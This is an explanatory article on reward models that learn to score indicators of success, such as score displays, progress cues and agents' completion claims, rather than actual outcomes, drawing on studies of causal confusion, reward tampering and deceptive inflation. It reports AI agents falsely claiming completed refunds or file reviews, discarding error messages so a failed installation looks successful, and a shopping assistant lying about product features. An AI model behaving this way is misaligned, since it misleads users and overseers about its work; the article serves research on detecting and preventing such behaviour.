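# Reward models that score displayed indicators of success rather than success itself

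## What a reward model sees and what it is meant to score

A reward model is a learned function that scores an agent's behaviour. Developers use the scores to train the agent or to measure how often it succeeds. They need such a function because many tasks have no built-in measure of success, such as a robot cleaning a table or a customer-service program issuing a refund. A reward model works only from a record of what happened, such as screen images, camera footage or text. That record usually contains direct evidence of success, but also indicators that can appear when the task has failed, such as a game's score display, an estimate of progress, or the agent's own statement that it has finished. Some reward models come to score these indicators, and can then give a failed task a high score.

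### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game or the text of a web page, takes an action, receives the next observation, and continues until the attempt ends. Its policy is its learned way of choosing actions, and a trajectory is the record of one attempt. For web-browsing agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) defines a trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations and actions that starts and ends with an observation, with each action accompanied by the agent's written reasoning for it. Some of the record therefore comes from the environment and some from the agent being judged. The reward is a number assigned to single steps or to the whole attempt, and training adjusts the policy to obtain more of it.

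In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that ordering food, answering email and running a business have no such score, and that the goal exists only in the user's intentions. Writing a reward by hand is risky even for modest tasks. A reward for scrambling an egg would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a simple approximation of such a function often leads to behaviour that maximises the formula without satisfying the person who wrote it. A person also can't score everything the agent does, since training may take thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead collected human judgements on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions,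 fitted a function to them, and used that function to score the rest.

Leike and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. This division depends on their explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it.

### Three ways to obtain a learned scorer

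The most direct method is regression on known rewards, which needs a task whose true reward is already available. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, ran expert policies in Atari games and simple grid worlds, labelled each transition with the reward the environment gave, and trained a neural network to predict that label from the images. This has no practical use as engineering, because anyone who has the true reward can train on it directly, but it is very useful as an experiment. The labels contain no human error, so if the network learns to compute the wrong thing, the labels are not the cause.

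Preference comparisons need no known reward. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function $\hat r$ with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise choices. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ stand for the observation and the action at step $t$ of a clip, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

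$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The formula adds up the predicted reward over each clip and gives the clip with the higher total a higher probability of being chosen. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50 percent, a lead of one unit gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three gives about 95 percent. Elo ratings in chess convert a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

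The formula has no term for whether the agent did the task. It fits the reward to people's choices, so the reward can depend on any feature of the clips that predicts those choices. This matters beyond Atari because the Bradley-Terry model is still the standard way to train reward models for language models from human feedback, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, comparisons worked much better than regression on the true reward totals, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size, but neither method was consistently better in the Atari games.

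A developer can also skip the fitting and prompt an existing language model, or a vision-language model that accepts images, to read the trajectory and judge it. Such a model is a grader, also called a "judge" or "verifier" in the literature. Lù and colleagues give theirs the goal and a representation of the trajectory, and ask whether the actions achieved the goal, whether they risked side effects, and whether the agent repeated actions without making progress. The answer is an estimate of what a human expert would have concluded, and a developer can convert it into a reward for training. The grader can check only what the representation includes, which may be a bare list of actions, or may be the agent's reasoning together with a final screenshot or a text outline of the final page.

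Three rates describe how well a grader does. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 20 of them really succeed. The grader passes 16 of the 20 successes and 16 of the 80 failures. Its recall, the share of real successes that it passes, is 80 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it passes, is 20 percent. Its precision, the share of passed attempts that are real successes, is 50 percent, because failures outnumbered successes four to one. Lù and colleagues treat precision as the main measure for training. Passing a failure teaches the agent to repeat it, whereas missing a success wastes a good example.

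### Outcome and indicator

The outcome of an attempt is whether the agent did the task. The state of the world and the instruction together determine this. An agent that puts the right box of cereal in an online basket has failed if the user asked it to buy the cereal, but has succeeded if the user asked it only to add the cereal to the basket.

Some benchmarks can measure the outcome almost directly. In tau-bench, a set of simulated airline and shop customer-service tasks, a program compares the final state of the database with the state a correct solution would leave. When such a check would take too many resources or be unsafe, a grader that reads only the trajectory can replace it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses this use. Even a programmed check can measure the outcome wrongly. One check in the benchmarks that Lù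 and colleagues studied accepted the answer "Acadia National Park" but rejected a full sentence naming the same park. Across their test set, the official rules had a recall of 55.9 percent against human experts' verdicts.

An indicator is anything visible in the trajectory that usually accompanies success but is not success itself. The indicators that cause trouble are the ones that predict success well. Training would tend to discard a sign unrelated to success, because it would be useless to the reward model.

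The environment itself displays some indicators, and the clearest example is the score counter in an Atari game. The outcome is an event in the game, such as a torpedo hitting an enemy submarine, and the counter's digits change when it occurs. Because a reward model could trivially infer the reward from those digits, Christiano and colleagues blacked out that area of the screen in all seven of their games. The precaution was sensible, since Michaud and colleagues later found that a reward model for Seaquest depended most consistently on the score display.

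Other indicators are estimates that an observer forms from the agent's behaviour, most commonly of its progress. In the racing game Enduro, the player should overtake other cars, which an untrained agent almost never does by chance. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's own reward, because it was rewarded long before its first success. But an agent can make progress without succeeding, for example by repeatedly closing the gap to the car ahead and dropping back without passing it.

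The agent can also make a completion claim, which is a statement in its reasoning or final message that the task is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. A failed attempt is a false success if the agent reports it as completed, and an honest failure if the agent reports that it failed or did not finish. Advani sorted 1,730 failed attempts on tau2-bench, the successor of tau-bench, by the wording of the agent's last message, and counted 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 that fitted neither description clearly. Hand labels for 200 cases matched this sorting 91.5 percent of the time.

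Newer agents still make claims that their own records contradict. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's working memory. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as touching it. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. The study compared this claim with the work performed and not with the quality of the result, so the figure is not quite a count of false successes. An agent could skip a file and still find every fault that mattered. But agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

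These indicators differ in how easily an agent can produce them without achieving the outcome. In an ordinary game, the agent must score to change the score display. Looking busy or nearly finished takes some effort. An agent can write "the refund has gone through" with no effort, but some graders accept that sentence as proof of the refund.

### Mis-specified rewards, misgeneralised goals and tampering

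The literature often groups this error with several others. Wang and colleagues list specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of "reward hacking". Even without those additions, the term is used loosely. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from cheating on a task that a user describes in a prompt, which can happen without any flawed reward. Both are behaviours of an agent, whereas reliance on an indicator is a property of the scorer and can be present before any agent has trained against that scorer.

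The boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the standard example of a mis-specified reward. Most people would take the aim of the game CoastRunners to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that they would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and repeatedly knocked over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The error was in the researchers' choice of reward, not in a learned model's scoring, since the agent did earn the points it was rewarded for.

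CoastRunners therefore bears only a superficial resemblance to the Atari score display. The score in CoastRunners was itself the reward, whereas the display in Seaquest was part of the image from which a network had to infer the reward. But once a reward model rewards an indicator, a policy trained against it also faces a mis-specified reward, and may exploit it much as the CoastRunners agent did.

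In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a starker case. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its reward falling further below zero.

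We can distinguish the two errors by the score the failed attempt receives. The CoinRun agent received no reward for running past the coin. If a reward model had learned to score "at the end of the level" instead of "has the coin", the same run would have received full marks. In both cases a learned function relies on a feature that matched the target throughout training, but that function is the policy in the first case and the reward in the second. Both can go wrong at once, a point that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes about imperfectly specified goals in general.

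Tampering means that the agent alters the device that measures its success. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) counts any improper influence on the reward function's code, the feedback that trains it, or the information that reaches it. For example, a flaw in Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. A reward model that relies on an indicator of success can give the wrong score even when the agent has not interfered with its code, feedback or inputs.

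Relying on an indicator can nevertheless make tampering worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear there in the latest camera view, which covers four squares. Elsewhere on the grid, the agent can pick up fake diamonds, which work like pictures taped to the camera lens. It earns the most by covering all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds. If the reward function counted the real diamonds in the goal area, the fakes would earn nothing. The reward function in this example is hand-written, but a learned one that relied on the same cue would create the same incentive.

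A false completion claim is a borderline case of input tampering. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relation between the facts and the observations outside its intended range. A designer who assumed reports would be honest might say that a false one does this. But the agent alters no sensor, file or code. It only writes text where it is meant to write text, so the claim is much easier to fake than a camera view and leaves no broken equipment to find.

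## Why a reward model learns the indicator instead of the outcome

A reward model can use any feature that predicts its labels. As long as an indicator and the outcome occur together, a model that relies on the indicator predicts the labels about as well as one that relies on the outcome, and sometimes better. It also does well on held-out data, because the two occur together there too. The error appears only when a policy trained on the scores finds behaviour that produces the indicator without the outcome.

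### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the error with a car. Two networks of the same design learn to drive by copying a human driver's recorded actions. The first is given images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The second is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light is an effect of braking, it is still off when a pedestrian steps out in front of the first network's car, and the car keeps going.

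Testing on held-out recordings cannot reveal the fault, because a human is driving in those too. The lamp lights when the driver brakes for pedestrians, so it predicts braking as well there as in the training recordings. Switching the lamp on and off by hand would reveal the fault, because the human driver would ignore the lamp and it would no longer predict braking.

De Haan and colleagues added a small symbol to the screens of Atari games to show the player's previous action. In Pong, a network given the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than a network without it, but played worse. They also reproduce earlier results from a simulated city, where one driving network had access to the car's past path and another did not. The network with the past path scored better on held-out driving (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better) but had about twice as many collisions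 (6.5 against 3.4).

Michaud and colleagues apply the brake light example to reward models. A reward model that learns from the same driver may give braking a high score whenever the light is on, and a policy trained on that score would probably be unsafe. A network that copies a driver goes wrong when it drifts into situations the recordings did not cover. Reward models have the additional problem that training actively pushes the policy towards such situations if they receive unearned reward.

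### Agreement, and ease of reading

Indicators usually agree with the labels in the training data because the agents that supplied the data mostly produced the indicators by succeeding. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red, the small one is blue, and the person prefers the large one. A reward model that uses only colour makes no errors on these data. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and no number of such comparisons would show whether the person cared about size or colour.

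Agreement alone does not determine which of the two features a network learns. Neural networks tend to learn the one that is easier to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). They built artificial datasets in which two hidden numbers each predicted the class of an example. The main feature gave the right class in 90 percent of cases and the shortcut in 85 percent, but they amplified the shortcut's signal in the input 64 times as strongly as the main feature's. Networks trained on these data relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and in some settings more than they relied on the main feature.

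Linear models showed little of this bias. Adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. The bias also appeared with images containing a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor.

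Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers, but their result probably carries over to reward models, because a reward model fitted to comparisons is a classifier that predicts which of two clips a person chose. Indicators also tend to be highly available. A score counter sits in a fixed place, whereas recognising a hit means relating several moving objects. Timing matters too. In Breakout, the counter updates one step after the reward, and Michaud and colleagues found that the reward model depended on the ball rather than the counter.

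A reward model that has learned the indicator will usually still do well on a held-out test, since developers normally draw the test cases from the same attempts as the training cases. The mix of attempts changes when a policy then trains against the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model can then learn to score answers by their length, and optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better. The paper calls this "causal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

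Two studies of language reward models suggest that ordinary accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different downstream performance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models that were accurate on text from other sources but inaccurate on the policy's own outputs trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Neither study identifies reliance on an indicator as the cause, but a reward model that relied on one would produce this pattern.

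### A worked example

A scorer that reads only an indicator of success can have higher test accuracy than one that judges the outcome. Suppose a banner reading "task complete" appears in 98 percent of successful attempts and 2 percent of failed ones. A scorer that reads only the banner will be right on 98 percent of held-out attempts. A second scorer ignores the banner and judges the outcome, which is harder to read, so it is right on only 90 percent of successes and 90 percent of failures. A developer who selects by test accuracy will choose the first scorer.

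Suppose a policy always produces the banner but succeeds in only 20 of every 100 attempts. The banner reader passes all 100, so its estimate of the success rate is 100 percent, which is 80 points too high. The outcome reader passes 18 of the 20 successes and wrongly passes 8 of the 80 failures, so its estimate is 26 percent, which is 6 points too high, even though its test accuracy is lower than the banner reader's.

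One might expect a scorer that used both clues to avoid the problem. It does not, at least if it fits the training data as well as possible. Assume that the banner and the outcome reading err independently. The banner then multiplies the odds of success by 49 (0.98 divided by 0.02), and a favourable outcome reading multiplies them by 9. The four possible records receive these scores:

| | Outcome looks like a failure | Outcome looks like a success |
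|---|---|---|
| No banner | 0.2% | 16% |
| Banner | 84% | 99.8% |

The reward model gives a score of 84 percent to an attempt that looks like a failure but has a banner, and 16 percent to one that looks like a success but has no banner. Starting from the top left-hand cell, a policy gains far more by producing the banner than by doing the task. These scores are the correct probabilities for the training data, not the result of poor fitting. They become wrong because the policy changes how often banners accompany failures.

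The 98 percent accuracy is also weak evidence that a scorer tracks the outcome rather than the banner. In a test set of 1,000 attempts, the banner and the label differ in only 20, so a scorer could get all 20 wrong and still be 98 percent accurate. This is why even a small amount of data that deliberately breaks the correlation is so useful. The example also makes an assumption that favors the outcome reader, which is that it stays 90 percent accurate on the new policy's attempts. Training a policy against the outcome reader would also reinforce failed attempts that the reader passes.

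### Three simulated tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested the whole sequence from labels to behaviour. They start from a causal diagram in which some features of the state, $x$, determine the true reward $r(x)$. The true reward and human error, $\eta$, determine which of two trajectories a person prefers. Other features, $z$, have no effect on the true reward but may correlate with $x$, either because the two share a cause or because of how someone collected the data. The learned reward $\hat r(x, z)$ takes both $x$ and $z$ as input and is trained only on the preferences. In a second version of the diagram, the true reward also depends on features $u$ that the reward model cannot observe.

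Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" only when a learned reward has low test error but a policy optimised for it performs badly under the true reward.

The three main tasks were all simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot must scratch a given spot on a person's arm. Each task has a hand-written true reward, which stood in for the human judge. The experimenters trained an expert policy on this reward, replaced anywhere from none to all of its moves with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts. Comparing every attempt with every other gave 52,326 labelled pairs. They tested the fitted reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 new attempts, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

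| Task | Test accuracy on pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Poor results like these could also occur because reinforcement learning failed to find good behaviour. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. The worse policy got the higher total in all three tasks (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher, 277.2 against 124.0 in Feeding, and 16.6 against 10.3 in Itch Scratching), so the optimiser had found behaviour that the learned reward scored highly.

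In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the learned reward rose a little with speed. The spinning arm reached speeds far outside the data, where even a small weight on speed produced a large total reward. On the test pairs, the same reward model had correctly ranked an attempt with a folded arm below one that reached the target.

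In the Feeding task, the reward model learned from the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance between them. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two quantities agree. They differ once the spoon passes the mouth, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the patient's face and behind the head.

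#### Distractors, noisy labels and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. They first removed distractors, inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and joint speeds. In Reacher this greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the problem came from the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The true reward depends on that position, so they could not remove it as irrelevant, but a reward model can still learn the wrong function of a relevant input.

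The label noise experiments simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the earlier part of each trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Noise made the policies much worse, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With the random judge and the one that skipped pairs, it was at least as high as with perfect labels. One reward model with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another that was trained on less data and had 98.5 percent.

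The distance between a learned reward and the true one can be measured with EPIC, which compares two reward functions over a chosen set of states. In Feeding with distractors present, the reward learned from the Bradley-Terry judge was closer to the true reward than the reward learned from perfect labels when EPIC was computed over the training attempts (0.136 against 0.165). Over the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, the order reversed (0.164 against 0.130), so a developer with only the first comparison would have picked the wrong reward model.

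The largest effect came from hiding information that the true reward depends on. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward had produced 97 percent success, removing the inputs that describe the food cut success to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still reached 99 percent without those inputs, so they weren't necessary for delivering the food. Success fell because the reward model needed them to determine whether the food had been delivered.

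In Itch Scratching, a scratch requires contact at the right place, movement from the previous point of contact, and limited force. The reward model failed to learn this combination even with perfect labels, no distractors, a larger network, more data and every relevant quantity among its inputs. Performance rose sharply only when the experimenters added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. This fits the finding on availability, since the low-level data contained the outcome, but in a form that was much harder to use than a few steady correlations.

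These tasks demonstrate the mechanism with ordinary state features, such as joint speeds and positions. None of them contains a score counter, a banner or an agent that reports on its own work, so the success rates don't measure how strongly a reward model would rely on a display. The failure is also not inevitable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward went wrong with 780 comparisons but roughly matched the true reward with 7,140 or more.

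Hwang and colleagues have since shown the same thing with a visible cue. Their reward models learned from images of a robot handling the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube had the same colour in every training example. When the experimenters swapped the colours, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 5 percent on the pulling task and from 83 percent to 17 percent on the picking task. Accuracy far below 50 percent means that the reward models usually preferred the wrong cube, so they were scoring colour rather than guessing about size.

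#### How much more data helped

Collecting more comparisons sometimes partly solves the problem. When Tien and colleagues increased the training set from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326 pairs, success in Feeding rose from 6 to 44 to 60 percent. In Reacher it rose only from 4 to 5 to 10 percent, and in Itch Scratching it never passed 2 percent. They also added new attempts from the policy being trained, ten per round for 50 rounds, and still found low test error alongside poor behaviour. Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task. Their method gives the reward model a person's stated reason for each preference. Reward models trained without it improved only marginally with more comparisons and soon levelled off.

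More data helps only sometimes because a larger sample from the same source keeps the same proportions. In the banner example, ten times as much data contains ten times as many attempts in which banner and outcome disagree, but these are still 2 percent of the total. A reward model that can judge the outcome more accurately than the banner indicates it may eventually learn from these attempts. One that judges the outcome with 90 percent accuracy will not, because following the banner is still right 98 percent of the time. If the cue and the outcome always agree, as with the coloured cubes, extra data contains no evidence against the cue.

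### When the evidence does not contain the outcome

In most of these cases, the reward model could in principle have determined the outcome from its inputs. In the food experiment it could not, but the labels were still correct because the hand-written reward that produced them accounted for the food. The problem is harder when the people who supply the labels cannot see the outcome either. For example, human evaluators could not tell that a simulated robot hand only seemed to grasp an object.

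Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse it mathematically. An agent produces a sequence of states $\vec s$ with a true total reward, or return, $G(\vec s)$. The evaluator sees only observations $\vec o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\vec s\,' \mid \vec o)$ about which sequences could lie behind them. The evaluator then judges the attempt by the average return under that belief:

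$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B(\vec s\,' \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s\,')$$

If a developer fits a reward model to this evaluator's comparisons in the ordinary way, and each state always produces the same observation, the model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. A policy trained on it therefore maximises how good its attempts look to the evaluator. For a single attempt, the overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it does not. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than those of a reference policy, normally the policy that is best under the true reward. The definition does not require the agent to intend to deceive.

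#### The silent log

In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an agent should install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads a log of the output. If the agent runs the CUDA installer normally, the log records either success or an error. If it runs the installer with a standard shell option that discards error messages, the log still records a success but shows no trace of a failure. If it stops after installing the drivers, the log is the same as after a hidden failure.

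The true return is 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the agent installs the drivers and stops, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails openly. If the agent hides the failure, the return is −5, assuming that users' dislike of not being told lowers it by 1.

Suppose an evaluator who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely. The apparent return is then −2, the average of −5 and 1. An open failure has an apparent return of −4, so discarding the error message makes a failure look 2 points better while actually making it 1 point worse. If the installation succeeds half the time, the honest policy has a true and apparent average of 3.5. The hiding policy has a true average of 3.0 but an apparent average of 4.5, so training selects it.

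More suspicion would help, but it takes a great deal. If $p$ is the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, and $r$ is the penalty for hiding, then hiding pays whenever

$$1 - p\,(5 + r) > -4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is five sixths, or about 83 percent, so an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure behind 80 percent of silent logs will still train the agent to hide failures. When Lang and colleagues fitted reward models to simulated evaluators with different levels of suspicion, the behaviour switched at the threshold given by the formula.

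The evaluator's belief may have been quite accurate for the agents that produced the first logs, some of which did stop early. But once the policy always attempts the installation and always discards errors, every silent log comes from a failed attempt, so the right value of $p$ is 1. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge its average return correctly, though they regard this as unrealistic. The banner failed in the same way, because how often a sign accompanies success depends on which policy produces the attempts.

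An evaluator's suspicion can also lead an agent to give up true reward so that the evaluator underestimates it less, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. For example, an agent might install a Python package with long, detailed logs that the user does not want, because an evaluator would otherwise doubt that the package was installed. Lang and colleagues again assume that each state always produces the same observation. They prove that if training on partial observations selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not also look best, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

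Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, so their analysis leaves out a worse case, in which the agent writes the evidence itself. They mention, but do not model, an AI system that manages someone's investments and falsely tells the owner that they are growing. An agent's claim that it completed a task is the same kind of evidence. In the installation example, the agent could only remove signs of failure from the log, but an agent that writes its own report can also add false signs of success.

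*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models as shopping assistants that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. Another language model played the customer and chose which conversation it preferred as soon as they ended, before finding out whether the purchase was suitable. During training, satisfaction ratings rose steadily while the customer's true benefit fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. In a second version, the customer learned a simulated result of the purchase before giving feedback. The customer was no better a judge, but it now had evidence about the outcome, and true benefit rose during training and ended positive. In the same situation, the assistant trained this way said that none of the options had 8K.

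### Why more comparisons cannot separate records that look alike

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced a version of this problem with the example of a tampered camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a case with two possible worlds: in one a diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The camera image is the same in both worlds, so a person who sees only the image must give the same answer in both. A model trained to predict that person's answers will also answer identically, however many images it trains on.

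Lang and colleagues prove a general version. In their model, the probability that the evaluator prefers observations $\vec o$ to $\vec o\,'$ is

$$P[\vec o \succ \vec o\,'] = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o\,')]\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{B}G$ is the average return under the evaluator's belief, $\beta$ measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better option, and the logistic function turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The true return $G$ enters the formula only through $\mathbf{B}G$. If another function $G'$ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation, then $G$ and $G + G'$ predict the same answers to every possible comparison. If $G'$ is also a sum of rewards for individual states, the comparisons cannot rule out $G + G'$, even with unlimited data and complete knowledge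 of what the evaluator believes.

The installation example contains such a $G'$. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent chose to discard errors, and its true value is 11 in both cases. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the comparisons determine only that their values average 11. Values of 1 for the normal success and 21 for the success with errors discarded would fit every answer the evaluator gives equally well, and a policy trained on those values would discard errors every time.

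This limit does not apply to every gap in the evidence. In the Python example, Lang and colleagues show that the other comparisons determine the missing value, because the same states recur in sequences that the evaluator can tell apart. They also ran four small experiments in which the learning procedure took the evaluator's beliefs into account. It found the truly optimal policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. It failed in a version of the CUDA example, where the ambiguity remained. The theory also predicted remaining ambiguity in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck. The method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which is hard to specify for real people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach further, but leaves tests with synthetic evaluators to future work.

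Even with correct labels, a reward model cannot distinguish successes from failures if it lacks the information the labeller used to tell them apart. Suppose an auditor inspects each computer and labels every attempt correctly, but the reward model receives only the log. If 95 percent of the attempts that produced a certain log succeeded, the best-fitting score for that log is 0.95, for successes and failures alike. Another million labels would only make this estimate more precise. If a policy later produces the same log but fails every time, the score is still 0.95.

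*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that a reward model that uses only the current observation can confuse situations that a model using the whole history can tell apart. If the histories are identical, the missing fact has to come from outside them. For example, if an installation log doesn't show whether the installation worked, someone could run a CUDA program on the machine and give the result to both the evaluator and the reward model.

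## Scoreboards in Atari games

Atari games are useful for testing reward models because they supply the true reward and many also show a running score. An experimenter can therefore check whether a model relies on the gameplay or the displayed score. Michaud and colleagues did this by directly examining networks they had fitted to true rewards. They chose this approach because a policy can be bad even when the reward model is good. They also expected a goal to be simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, and so easier to recover from a network.

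### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

A saliency map marks how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output. For small images, Michaud and colleagues used the gradient. They took a transition from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ and computed

$$\frac{\partial \hat r(s, s')}{\partial (s, s')}$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the predicted reward changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. It only covers small changes, and a single pixel in an Atari image rarely matters by itself. The Atari analysis therefore used occlusion maps, which are heat maps of how far the predicted reward moves when one patch of the screen is blurred at a time. Blurring removes information about where an object is or, across several frames, how it has moved.

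Neither kind of map shows what the network computes from the region it highlights. A goal might be highlighted because the network rewards reaching it or because the network rewards its absence. Michaud and colleagues tested such explanations by feeding the network handmade images, including some that the environment would never produce. These counterfactual inputs take longer to make than a map, but they can refute a specific hypothesis.

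### A reward for missing goal blocks

The simplest case was a gridworld, an 11-by-11 greyscale image containing an agent and a goal block. At the start of each episode, the block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. To compute it, the environment's code found the block in the image from before the move and checked whether the agent covered that spot in the image from after it.

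The learned reward model's gradient was far larger for the image after the move than for the image before it, so the model was hardly using the block's earlier position. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was. This shortcut always matched the true reward on the training data, because a block disappeared only when the agent stood on it.

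They then changed the number of blocks by hand. With the block erased, the model returned a value close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With blocks in both corners and the agent arriving at one of them, it returned a value close to 0, and with many blocks on the grid it returned a negative number. The correct value in both cases was 1. They refined their guess after the last result, since the model was evidently subtracting reward for visible blocks, not just checking whether there were any.

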